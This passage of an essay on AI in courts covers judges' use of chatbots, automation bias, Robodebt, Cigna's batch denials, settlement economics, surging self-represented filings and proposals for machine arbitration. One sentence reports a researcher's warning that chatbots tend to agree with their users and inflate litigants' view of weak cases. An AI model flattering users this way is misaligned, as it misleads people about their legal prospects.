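Judges with the full training submitted about 212 prompts each, so a fifth would be about 40 such requests per judge. The logs don't record what judges did with the answers. A judge may have weighed the case carefully afterwards or pasted the answer into her ruling. At the typical level of exposure, courts with trained judges closed 6.3 percent more cases, and the rate of appeals did not rise. The appeal rate is reassuring about quality, but it doesn't show whether the judge or the machine decided a case, because a losing party cannot appeal against delegation that nobody can see.

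The training seems to have changed how judges used the assistant. It warned them that open-ended legal questions often produce invented answers, and trained judges asked fewer of them and used the assistant more to improve and summarize text. So warning judges about a specific task can lead them to do less of it, at least when they are also taught what to do instead. The study did not test whether judges would notice a wrong answer.

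Even judges who are careful now might lose the ability to notice bad recommendations. The best evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find precancerous growths. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before the clinics adopted it. The study was not randomized, so something else may have caused the drop, and spotting a growth on a screen is unlike weighing testimony. But a judge who seldom writes a ruling from scratch could plausibly get worse at writing one too.

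### When the model follows the law better

Deference is less worrying if the machine is right. In two experiments, the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran gave language models cases that federal judges had decided in earlier research. In *Judge AI*, the case was an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Some of the 31 judges read about a remorseful defendant who later worked for reconciliation, and others about one who mocked the tribunal. The defendant's behavior should have made no legal difference. The precedent the judges received also varied, supporting either upholding the conviction or reversing it.

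When the precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 attempts, while the judges upheld it 40 percent of the time. None of the judges' written explanations mentioned sympathy, though it had probably influenced them. The analysts also left a probable influence out of their reasons, so written reasons are weak evidence of how anyone decided, with or without AI.

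War crimes appeals are unusual, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with a car accident. The task was to decide which state's law applied, which determined whether the injured passenger could recover $750,000 or only $250,000 for pain and suffering. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 judges did so 52 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

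Posner and Saran warn that some of the judges' departures may not have been errors. In half of the versions, the law was a flexible standard that left room for discretion. Judges may also sometimes be right to bend a rule that produces an unjust result. But which state's law applies is a routine question, and it is hard to attribute the 52 percent figure to good judgment. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner thinks models are unlikely to replace judges soon.

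No judge in these experiments saw a model's answer, so the experiments cannot show whether judges would follow one. They do show that if judges did, litigants could get more consistent rulings and sympathetic defendants could lose an advantage they were never legally supposed to have. The experiments also give judges a good reason to defer. A judge who learns that the model is more reliable than she is on some type of question would be sensible to stop second-guessing it there, and she would decide less herself with each type of question she left to it.

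### Decisions by the hundred thousand

Agencies and insurers decide far more cases than judges do, usually with much less time for each, and the worst examples come from them.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and so to have been overpaid while on benefits. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies with employers. Under the scheme, the person had to disprove the debt, and reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

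When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been neither fair nor lawful. For many debts no official looked at the figures, so the scheme is not really a case of automation bias. Some members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, who had the time and authority to look, did notice the problem, and from 2017 they ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings and kept using the method on everyone else.

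The American insurer Cigna provides a closer example of a decision made by humans in name only. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that a Cigna computer system flagged claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process was a simple check of billing codes for low-cost procedures that patients had already received, and that it helped pay doctors faster. In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the practice to go ahead.

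Cigna's doctors and Utah's judges both worked from files and had full authority to reject the computer's recommendations. The judges disagreed with them about half the time, but at 1.2 seconds per case, the doctors had almost no time to consider disagreeing.

### Does requiring a human help?

Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring a real human review, the obvious remedy after a case like Cigna's, can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 40 such policies and found that they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests people can't. The promise of a human check makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise struggle to justify. When the tool causes harm, both the agency and the vendor can blame the person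 assigned to oversee it.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public would then have to approve through a democratic process. He also complains that human overseers have many cases to review and tight schedules (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

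The usual reply is that oversight fails because organizations do it badly, and that it works when reviewers have time, information and authority. The Wisconsin trial supports this, since judges there rejected many recommendations and were more accurate than the assessment alone. Other evidence suggests that the reviewer's information matters. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, described in *Man and machine*, some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they noticed violent charges and aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which are a weak predictor of misbehavior.

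The second group is a problem for the reply, because all 62 judges had the authority to override the algorithm, and while some used it to correct errors, others added new ones. In Virginia, when judges departed from the algorithm, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Time, information and authority are therefore necessary for useful oversight but do not guarantee it, and Green is right that somebody should check whether an arrangement works before relying on it.

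The best predictor of deference seems to be how much more work it takes to disagree than to agree. Judges setting bail can disagree with almost no extra work, and they do so very often. A doctor reviewing a batch of denials has to open a file to disagree, which almost none do. Deference also grows when the recommendation comes with an argument, when the reviewer has no settled practice, and when the reviewer sees nothing that would reveal a mistake. Fear of blame led Kentucky's judges to ignore advice to release people, but it would lead a judge to follow advice to keep someone in jail.

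By these standards, how judges respond to risk scores is a poor guide to how they would respond to draft rulings. A draft comes with an argument, and rejecting it could take a judge an afternoon. She still has advantages over Cigna's doctors, including legal training and two parties who will point out mistakes. But a Brazilian judge with less than an hour for each ruling would need to spend much of that time reading the file to find out whether the draft was wrong.

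## Whether AI will bring more trials or fewer

The time a judge has to check an AI's draft depends on how many cases people file and how many of those they settle, and AI could change both. If AI makes lawsuits cheaper to run, more people could afford a trial, which would ease one of the pressures that made trials rare. Judges will have more cases and less time for each if it mainly makes lawsuits cheaper to start.

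### When two sides can settle

Economists use a simple condition for whether a civil case can settle: the gap between the awards the two sides expect must be no larger than their combined trial costs. Call the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning p, the defendant's estimate of that same chance q, the award J and the combined costs C. They can settle when

(p − q) × J ≤ C

Suppose a supplier sues a customer for $100,000. She thinks she has a 60 percent chance of winning and he thinks she has a 40 percent chance, so the awards they expect differ by $20,000. Taking the case to a verdict would cost each of them $25,000. She expects $60,000 from a trial but would keep $35,000 after costs, so she should accept any offer above that. He expects to lose $40,000 plus his own costs, so he should be willing to pay up to $65,000. The table shows what happens if AI cuts their costs to $7,500 each,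 and then if prediction tools also bring their estimates to 52 and 48 percent.

| | Gap in expected awards | Combined costs | Least she accepts | Most he pays | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $20,000 | $50,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 | Yes |
| Cheaper litigation | $20,000 | $15,000 | $52,500 | $47,500 | No |
| Cheaper litigation and better predictions | $4,000 | $15,000 | $44,500 | $55,500 | Yes |

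Cheaper litigation makes settling harder because the two sides save less by avoiding a trial, while better predictions of the outcome at trial make settling easier. Even when a deal is possible, people sometimes fail to reach one because they bargain badly or want a court to hear their case.

Lower costs can also help people who never go to trial, by making their right to one effective. The customer whose builder owed $8,000 had no effective right to a trial when one would have cost $15,000. If AI cut that cost to $5,000, the customer could credibly threaten to sue, and a builder who expected to lose would do better to pay without a trial.

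### Who would buy a prediction

In *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, the economist Gans (2024) asks when litigants would pay for an AI prediction of their own case. He assumes that the prediction is always right and that a buyer can prove what it was. If a supplier in a dispute with a customer buys a prediction and it favors her, she shows it to him. If she buys one and doesn't show it, he can infer that it went against her. Either way, both know who would win and have no reason to go to trial.

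If the two sides already agree on the odds, they would settle anyway, so they settle without buying the prediction and save the fee. Litigants buy predictions when they disagree about the odds, including when they disagree so much that they would otherwise go to trial. In the second row of the table, a perfect prediction would be worth up to $7,500 to either side, which is what each would save by avoiding the trial. If either side bought it, they would settle. A side with higher trial costs would value the prediction more.

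In Gans's model, no case goes to trial once a prediction is on sale at the right price. Real predictions will be less reliable than those in the model, especially about juries. Gans cites Blue J, an existing product that forecasts how courts will apply tax law. But judges already often resolve disputes about what the law means in a written ruling without a trial, and trials are mostly for disputes about facts, such as which of two witnesses is telling the truth. Tools that are good at predicting rulings on the law but bad at predicting which witness will be believed would therefore prevent fewer trials than the model implies.

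A prediction also narrows the gap only if both sides believe it. Two people who consult separate chatbots may end up further apart. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Or Cohen-Sasson, who directs a law and AI lab at the University of Miami, warns that AI tends to agree with its users, whereas a lawyer might have told them their case was weak. If a chatbot raised the supplier's estimate to 75 percent and the customer's stayed at 40 percent, they could settle only if a trial would cost them a combined $35,000 or more.

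### The case for a revival

In *AI's Role in Reviving Texas Jury Trials*, the Texas litigators Vital and Clark (2025) hope that AI will bring about a "renaissance" of the jury trial. They blame much of its decline on the expense of pretrial work, especially motions and discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. They report that AI already cuts the time lawyers spend reviewing documents by up to 70 percent, and that it can draft briefs in minutes and help lawyers rehearse cross-examination. If the savings reach clients, a trial could again be a sensible way to resolve a dispute.

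The mechanism is sound, but the savings would have to be large. Discovery accounts for roughly a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it, according to *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). If discovery made up half the costs in the supplier's case, and AI removed 70 percent of the whole discovery bill rather than just 70 percent of the cost of review, combined costs would fall from $50,000 to $32,500. The two sides would still settle, because that is well above the $20,000 gap.

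By the eve of trial, both sides have already paid for discovery and cannot get the money back by settling, so its cost no longer affects whether they settle. Cheaper discovery therefore makes trials more likely mainly by letting more cases reach that point. Vital and Clark also recommend tools that estimate likely damages from past Texas verdicts, but these could easily lead to more settlements rather than more trials.

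The argument for a revival hardly applies to criminal cases, because a defendant who pleads guilty to avoid ten years in prison would still have that reason if document review were cheaper. AI might help an overworked public defender prepare more cases for trial, but it would help prosecutors in the same way. A prosecutor who could try ten defendants out of a hundred instead of five could more easily convince each of them that she would go to trial if he refused to plead guilty.

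### Why costs may not fall

Curl, a law student, and Kapoor and Narayanan, both computer scientists, doubt that AI will make civil disputes cheaper to resolve. They distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and contracts, from what clients want, such as winning or settling on good terms. Winning often depends on having better lawyers than the other side. If both sides can write twice as many motions for the same money, each has a reason to do so, but neither gains much. Suppose that in the supplier's case AI makes every legal task 70 percent cheaper, but each side does three times as many tasks. Combined costs would be $45,000, only slightly less than before, and the case would settle.

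Curl and colleagues' main precedent is the move from paper to digital documents. Searching became easier, but there was much more to search, and lawyers could run up an opponent's costs by asking for too much or by burying the useful pages. Lawyers had done this with paper too. One side reportedly printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper so that reading them would be sickening. Large American companies' average spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence on discovery is limited and that it is hard to show what digitization caused. The companies may also have faced more or bigger lawsuits.

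Newer evidence suggests both sides are producing more paperwork. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted docket entries, which are the filings, orders and scheduled events a court records in each case. Between the years before ChatGPT and mid-2025, the average number in a case's first six months rose from 16.9 to 23.3 where a party had no lawyer, and from 18.2 to 22.5 where both sides had one. The increase fits an arms race between the two sides, but it would also happen if everyone found drafting easier.

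AI can also change the terms of a settlement without changing the number of trials. In Gans's model, the two sides split the savings from avoiding a trial equally. If both give the supplier a 50 percent chance of winning and a trial would cost each of them $25,000, they settle for $50,000. If AI then cuts the customer's costs to $5,000 but leaves the supplier's unchanged, they settle for $40,000, so the supplier gets $10,000 less.

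An arms race cannot go on forever, partly because courts limit the length of filings. Curl and colleagues expect judges' time to become the limit once legal work is cheap enough. They cite a forecast from Arbel's *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025) that litigation will grow two- to fivefold, which they call very rough but conservative. Judges could then take longer over each case, delegate more to assistants or make it harder to sue. Arbel fears the last of these. He expects overloaded courts to narrow people's rights, so that litigants who do reach court find less protection there. He wants courts to adopt AI themselves to avoid this.

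A large increase in cases would mostly take up the time judges spend reading filings and writing rulings, not their time in court. Reading filings and writing rulings is also the work a language model can most easily take over.

### AI-drafted filings and additional filings

Stanford researchers looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four state courts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of complaints with such signs rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) notes that this figure excludes debt collection cases and reports a similar share in San Francisco. Among Santa Clara complaints from people without lawyers, the share rose from 19 percent in 2024 to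 72 percent in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

These numbers depend heavily on how researchers set up the software that detects AI writing. On one set of 2026 Santa Clara complaints, the same detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent as its settings changed. Legal writing is full of stock phrases, which give little evidence of whether AI wrote the text. To choose sensible settings, the Stanford team collected nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found invented citations, so AI had almost certainly written part of them. The team then estimated how many complaints were more like these filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. But people who cite invented cases are careless users of AI, so the method may miss lawyers who edit a model's draft well, which would make the estimate too low.

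A complaint written with AI adds to the number of lawsuits only if it would not have been filed otherwise. Law360 describes Nan Zhong, a software manager who contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations about suing universities that had rejected his son. None took the case, so he and his son wrote the complaints with AI. Those lawsuits would probably not exist without it. But a law firm that uses AI to draft a complaint it would have filed anyway does not add to a judge's workload. To find out whether AI is adding cases, researchers have to look at how many people file.

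People without lawyers are filing far more cases in federal courts. Shah and Levy found that they were involved in an average of 23,210 civil cases a year from 2005 to 2022, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. That number rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. The growth in all civil cases is smaller and depends on the comparison. Shah and Levy put the 2025 total 14.4 percent above the earlier average. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared quarterly averages before and after ChatGPT's release and found an increase of only 2.9 percent. Cases brought without a lawyer rose by 54.7 percent, while cases brought by lawyers fell by 3.2 percent. Federal courts are still a long way from what Arbel forecast.

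AI probably explains a good part of the increase, but Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts is right, as quoted in Law360, that nobody has shown how many of these lawsuits would not have come to court without it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew, and that the largest jump came in 2025, when federal agencies were dropping cases they would once have brought on people's behalf. Debt is not a very convincing explanation, because people who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, and Shah and Levy found that the number of federal defendants without lawyers fell slightly while the number of plaintiffs without them nearly doubled. The retreat of federal agencies fits the 2025 figures better, but it cannot explain the growth in 2023 and 2024.

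There is less evidence from other courts. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil cases in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts said that court administrators did not know whether AI was responsible. Debt collection cases, which courts usually count as contract disputes, were growing quickly that year, so AI may have had little to do with the increase.

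The head of one tribunal is much surer that AI is increasing his caseload. *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (Tomlinson and Meers, 2026) quotes him as saying that it had grown from a little over 30,000 matters a year to about 44,000 in 2024–25, and that he expected at least 50,000 the following year. He called AI "the only reasonable inference" as to the cause, and said his tribunal's performance had begun to slip.

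The extra federal cases do not seem to be producing trials. Among cases involving people without lawyers that ended within six months, judges dismissed about 60 percent before ChatGPT and 63 percent afterwards, according to Shah and Levy. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of complaints with signs of AI, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. The number of federal civil trials fell every year from 2022 to 2025. Some cases from 2024 and 2025 may still reach trial, so it is too early to rule out a revival.

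### Courts that are already flooded

Debt collection shows what can happen when filing becomes cheap for one side. Companies called debt buyers purchase unpaid bills from the original lenders and sue the people who supposedly owe them, often in bulk. Curl and colleagues report that debt lawsuits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, helped by technology much simpler than a language model. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) puts the number at up to 4.7 million in 2022.

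Very few debt cases involve a trial, or even a negotiation. If a defendant does not respond, the court issues a default judgment, which means the plaintiff wins without anyone considering the facts. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) found that more than 70 percent of debt cases ended this way in places with data. *Default Procedures*, a law review article, argues that courts often rubber-stamp complaints when defendants do not appear. One woman in Michigan lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill that she did not know she owed.

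Some defendants who do turn up never see a judge. American Banker's *Courthouse 'Rocket Dockets' Give Debt Collectors Edge Over Debtors* describes Maryland courtroom sessions run by clerks and bailiffs, where creditors' lawyers called people up one at a time to discuss payment. The debtors were not legally required to talk to the lawyers, but it was unclear how many realized that. Human judgment had already largely disappeared from these cases when people began proposing to replace it with AI.

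Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that California, Connecticut and Minnesota require creditors to document their claims, but that courts there may not be checking the documents thoroughly. The main trial court in Los Angeles is working with Stanford on AI that helps staff check such documents. In early tests, reviewers using AI made 53 percent fewer errors and took 33 percent less time. AI could increase the human attention these cases get, because they often get hardly any now. But spending a third less time on each case lets the same staff handle only about one and a half times as many, and St. Louis County, Missouri, had almost twice as many debt cases in 2025 as in 2019.

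AI could also help the people being sued. New York offers them a form with boxes to tick, but one of the defenses listed is "laches", which means that the plaintiff waited too long to sue. A chatbot could explain the term in a sentence, although a company that offers one for this purpose risks breaking the rules against practicing law without a license. If chatbots led a tenth of the people who now lose by default to respond instead, those defendants would benefit, and courts would have about 330,000 more contested cases to decide each year, based on Pew's figures.

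### Which cases could return to trial

Trials are most likely to return in civil disputes where a lot of money is at stake and the sides disagree about something software predicts badly. Suppose two companies remember a crucial meeting differently, and no one took notes. A prediction tool would have little evidence to use, so the companies' estimates of the outcome could stay far apart. If AI cut their costs faster than their lawyers found new work, and a judge was available, they might well go to trial. If they were arguing about a standard clause that courts had interpreted many times, they would probably settle, even with the same savings.

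Most of the new cases come from people without lawyers, whose claims judges usually dismiss based on the written filings alone, or from debt buyers, whose claims usually go unanswered. These cases add to judges' work without adding many trials. Their growth supports the third premise, that human adjudicators face the conditions that made trials rare, most clearly in state courts with huge caseloads. Federal courts are a weaker example, because Shah and Levy found that they were still closing cases involving people without lawyers as quickly as before the pandemic.

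The price of a trial pushed parties to choose to bargain, but a backlog pushes the court to find a faster way to decide cases, and the parties may have no say in it. Courts may be slow to respond. Ed Walters, of the legal technology company Clio, says in Law360's *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (2026) that they will take much longer than law firms to adopt AI because buying anything is slower and harder for them. In the meantime, litigants will be using AI to write filings that judges mostly still read without it.

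## Choosing a quick machine ruling over a long wait for a judge

An overloaded court could offer litigants an AI ruling now instead of a judge's ruling later. Curl and colleagues discuss a version of this in which AI arbitration runs alongside the ordinary courts. An AI system would decide a case if both sides freely chose it, and a judge would decide the rest. This is the closest parallel to plea bargaining, because litigants who could have had a human judge give one up in return for a faster ruling.

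The proposal has clear attractions. Someone fighting an automated debt lawsuit might prefer a quick machine ruling to years of waiting, while someone with more to lose could insist on a judge. Each case decided by machine would free some of a judge's time for the people who most wanted a judge to hear them. Courts could also compare the two tracks on speed, cost and litigants' satisfaction instead of relying on vendors' claims.

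That comparison would be less informative than it seems, because litigants would choose their own track. If simple unpaid invoices went to the machine and bitter family disputes went to judges, the machine would look quicker and more popular regardless of how well it decided cases. A court could get better evidence by taking litigants willing to accept either track and assigning them at random.

### How the budget decides the wait

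Suppose a claimant seeks £10,000 and has a 50 percent chance of winning, whether a machine or a judge decides. She needs the money soon, so she divides the value of any payment by 1.2 for each year she has to wait. A machine ruling today is worth £5,000 to her on average, while a judge's ruling in two years is worth about £3,470. She should wait for the judge only if her chance of winning before the judge is above 72 percent.

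Suppose 80 percent of cases move to the machine track, and the wait for a judge is proportional to the number of cases per judge. The table shows how the wait would change depending on how many judges the courts keep.

| | Wait for a judge | Value of a 50% chance before a judge | Chance she needs there to prefer waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 2 years | £3,470 | 72% |
| 80% leave, all judges kept | about 5 months | £4,650 | 54% |
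| 80% leave, judges cut by 80% | 2 years | £3,470 | 72% |
| 80% leave, judges cut by 90% | 4 years | £2,410 | over 100% |

If the court keeps all its judges, the wait for a judge gets shorter, and some of the people who left would probably come back. If it cuts them by 90 percent, the remaining tenth must hear a fifth of the cases. The claimant would still have a formal right to a judge, but she would be foolish to use it, because even a certain win would be worth only about £4,820 to her, less than an even chance of winning was worth before the machine.

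A finance ministry could make a cut of this size without being hostile to judges. If 80 percent of the cases left, it would naturally ask why the court still needed all its staff. It could also cut too deeply by accident, because easy cases would probably leave first. If the cases that left had taken only 40 percent of judges' time, cutting 80 percent of the judges would leave the remaining 20 percent with 60 percent of the work, and the wait would triple to six years.

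Reversing the cut could be difficult. Curl and colleagues cite Arbel's estimate that even moving all U.S. civil legal aid money, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30 percent. They are more hopeful than Arbel about finding other sources of money, such as a tax on investors who fund lawsuits.

The example is more encouraging than plea bargaining in one way. A defendant who pleads guilty frees the prosecutor to threaten somebody else, but a litigant who accepts a machine ruling lets everyone behind her in the queue for a judge move up. Her choice harms them only if the court then reduces the judge's hours by the time she saved.

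A slow human track would also drive away some litigants sooner than others. Dividing the value of a win by 1.2 for each year of waiting suits someone who is behind on the rent or borrowing on a credit card. A company that can borrow at 5 percent a year would wait two years for a judge if its chance of winning there were above 55 percent, and four years if it were above 61 percent. Judges could end up working mainly for people with enough money to wait.

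### What people choose when offered both

The 80 percent in the example is invented, and no court has yet shown how many litigants would leave. The nearest evidence comes from surveys and experiments. Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, asked 3,971 Americans to imagine one of four decisions: a coffee shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a disputed traffic ticket. 65 percent chose a human over an algorithm when the error rates of both were unknown and nothing else differed.

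Bambauer and Risch report that this reversed once the algorithm was faster or cheaper, with 65 percent choosing it. Their more detailed figures, which average over different error rates, suggest that money mattered more than time. When the algorithm had no advantage in price or speed, 38 percent chose it. That rose to 47 percent when it was only faster, 57 percent when it only offered better terms, and 66 percent when it did both. In the traffic case, just under half chose it even when it was faster. Many people might therefore still choose a human if speed were the algorithm's only advantage, although nobody in the survey was waiting for a ruling.

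The survey also randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the decider, then offered the chance to switch. With price and speed equal, 48 percent of those who started with the algorithm kept it, but only 28 percent of those who started with a human switched to it. A court could probably move many litigants to the machine track just by starting them there and making them fill in a form to get a judge.

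*False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) measured how many mistakes people would accept for a quicker decision on welfare benefits. For each week saved, Americans accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections, and British participants about 5 points. Benefit claimants were less willing to let AI decide. Other participants overestimated claimants' willingness, and in Britain they did so even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

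The gap between claimants and others was only about six points on a 100-point scale, but it should concern officials who design a machine track for people poorer than themselves. It also complicates the prediction that poorer litigants would leave first, because they have the most to gain from a quick payment but may trust the machine least. Still, people who dislike a policy can accept the offer anyway if they need the money for rent.

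A popular machine track could also be unfair. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 people choose between pairs of decision-makers for bail or loans. Participants cared most about how many released defendants committed crimes or how many borrowers failed to repay, and least about whether wrongful refusals fell equally on white and minority applicants.

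People may also choose a machine without thinking its decisions are better. In *Ruled by robots*, an online experiment by Chugunova and Luhan (2024), more than 60 percent of participants chose an algorithm over a person to redistribute earnings, yet participants viewed human decisions more favorably. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people consider proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge, but that a hearing and more understandable decisions narrow the gap.

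The machine's role seems to matter too. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* describes work by Sela in which people considered a procedure fair when software mediated a dispute but not when it arbitrated. Even for mediation, participants in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) named the missing human element as a risk more often than anything except errors, though some expected to be relieved not to face a judge. Most people seem to have a modest preference for human judges, and many would give it up for a large enough benefit.

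### When giving up a judge is a real choice

A litigant can make a real choice only if she knows what she is giving up. A machine track could easily inform her better than plea bargaining informs a defendant, who has to rely on his lawyer's guess about what a jury would do and may not have seen all the evidence. A court could publish how long the machine and judge tracks take and how often their rulings are overturned on appeal. A claimant without a lawyer would still need someone to explain what a judge might notice that the machine would not.

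She must also be able to bear the alternative. Most people could wait five months for a judge, but four years would be too long for someone who needs the money at stake to keep a home. It would be worse for a parent in a custody case, because the child would grow up in the meantime. The alternative to a guilty plea is usually harsher still, since the defendant may face many extra years in prison.

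Nobody should punish her for refusing a machine ruling, either, as the prosecutor punished Paul Hayes for turning down a plea bargain. A queue that existed before the offer is not a punishment in this sense. But a court that saves money whenever somebody accepts a machine ruling also influences how long the others wait. Its position would be similar to the prosecutor's, because it would want people to give up a right and could make that right harder to keep. Charging more for a human hearing would create the same problem.

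Consent is harder in civil cases because the opponent also has a right to a judge and may gain from delay. Suppose the claimant is suing a company that can borrow at 5 percent a year. The company expects to pay £5,000 after a machine ruling now, but paying the same sum after a judge's ruling in two years would cost it only about £4,540 in today's money. If both sides must agree, as they must for the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, the company will refuse. If the claimant alone can choose, the company loses its right to a judge without its consent.

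The two sides might still make a deal. If the claimant capped her claim at £9,000, a machine ruling would be worth £4,500 to her, much more than waiting, and would cost the company slightly less than waiting. Both would sign, but she would have given up £500 on average because she was in more of a hurry. This resembles a plea bargain, except that the claimant is under pressure instead of the defendant. A court could reduce the pressure by adding interest to late awards, which would remove much of the company's gain from delay.

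A party's odds of winning may also differ between the two tracks. In *Judge AI*, human judges were influenced by sympathy and the language models were not. A sympathetic claimant with a weak legal case would therefore want a judge, and her opponent would want the machine. If both parties had to agree to use the machine, many such cases would stay with judges.

Consent can also come too early to mean much. Curl and colleagues assume that both sides choose freely, but they note the common complaint that companies impose arbitration on customers and employees through non-negotiable contracts. A customer who clicked "agree" on a phone contract without reading the arbitration clause could be treated as having chosen AI arbitration years before any dispute arose.

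Parties may also lose a judge's decision without waiving it. If a judge takes a ruling from a language model without telling them, they cannot refuse it and they receive nothing in return. Guilty pleas leave court records, which scholars used to discover that trials were vanishing. Nobody could compile similar figures for rulings that judges secretly took from a model.

Secret use of AI by judges would also defeat the purpose of the two-track proposal. The claimant who waits two years for a judge gives up about £1,530 in value to get a human decision. If the judge then signs a model's draft without weighing the case, the claimant gets a machine decision that she could have had much sooner.

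### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

If people can sensibly trade away a human decision, they may not need a right to one, but many governments think they do. The paper *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed human review of important automated decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues that no such general right is justified. He is mainly concerned with decisions that governments make in large numbers, such as those on welfare and bail, and says that many matters now settled at trial fall outside his argument.

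Huq first asks whether a right to a human decision could protect accuracy. He argues that American law promises a process that keeps errors acceptably rare, but not a correct result for everyone. Since machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do, a concern for accuracy may favor the machine. *Man and machine* describes a 2018 study in which an algorithm outperformed judges on bail. The judges tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to be too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. In the Wisconsin trial, however, the judges predicted better than the risk assessment did. Accuracy therefore cannot support either a general right to a human or a general preference for machines.

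People may also want to take part in decisions about them, even if this doesn't change the result. Huq replies that criminal defendants mostly take part through lawyers and may find the proceedings as baffling as an algorithm. A hurried official may also humiliate a welfare applicant more than a computer would. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) and thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions, at least for some purposes. He points out that eBay customers who use its automated dispute tool are more likely to return to the site than those who never have a dispute. That finding may not apply to evictions, which are very different from disappointing purchases.

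Human review may matter most when the machine lacks a crucial fact. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman seeking federal housing assistance, and the error was discovered only because one person looked into it. Huq answers that reviewers also overturn correct decisions, and that the people who appeal may be those with the most money or education rather than those the machine wronged. In 2005, the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion by making federal sentencing guidelines advisory, and differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply. Huq would rather improve the system for everyone than review cases one by one.

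This is a good argument about future applicants, but it does little to help Taylor. Individual appeals can also reveal that a system needs fixing, as they did with Robodebt.

Huq also doubts that governments owe everyone a reasoned decision, since police stops and the Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals often come without explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) accepts that a driver filmed passing a red light needs little explanation, but says reasons matter more when officials use complex statistical methods to assign benefits and burdens. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* goes further, arguing that a judge must reach the right result for the right reasons and that AI cannot do this because it works from statistical correlations and causal inferences. Human judges may also fail this test if sympathy sways them, as it seemed to in *Judge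 AI*.

Huq distinguishes evidence about averages from evidence about the particular case. If a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, but a friend in the room can see whether it is. Huq thinks evidence like the owner's is good enough for predicting whether a defendant will miss court, but worse for blaming someone for a past act, because punishing people on the basis of averages does not deter them. Trials are mostly about past acts. However, a language model that reads the emails in a dispute has evidence more like the friend's, so this objection counts more against risk scores than against AI judges.

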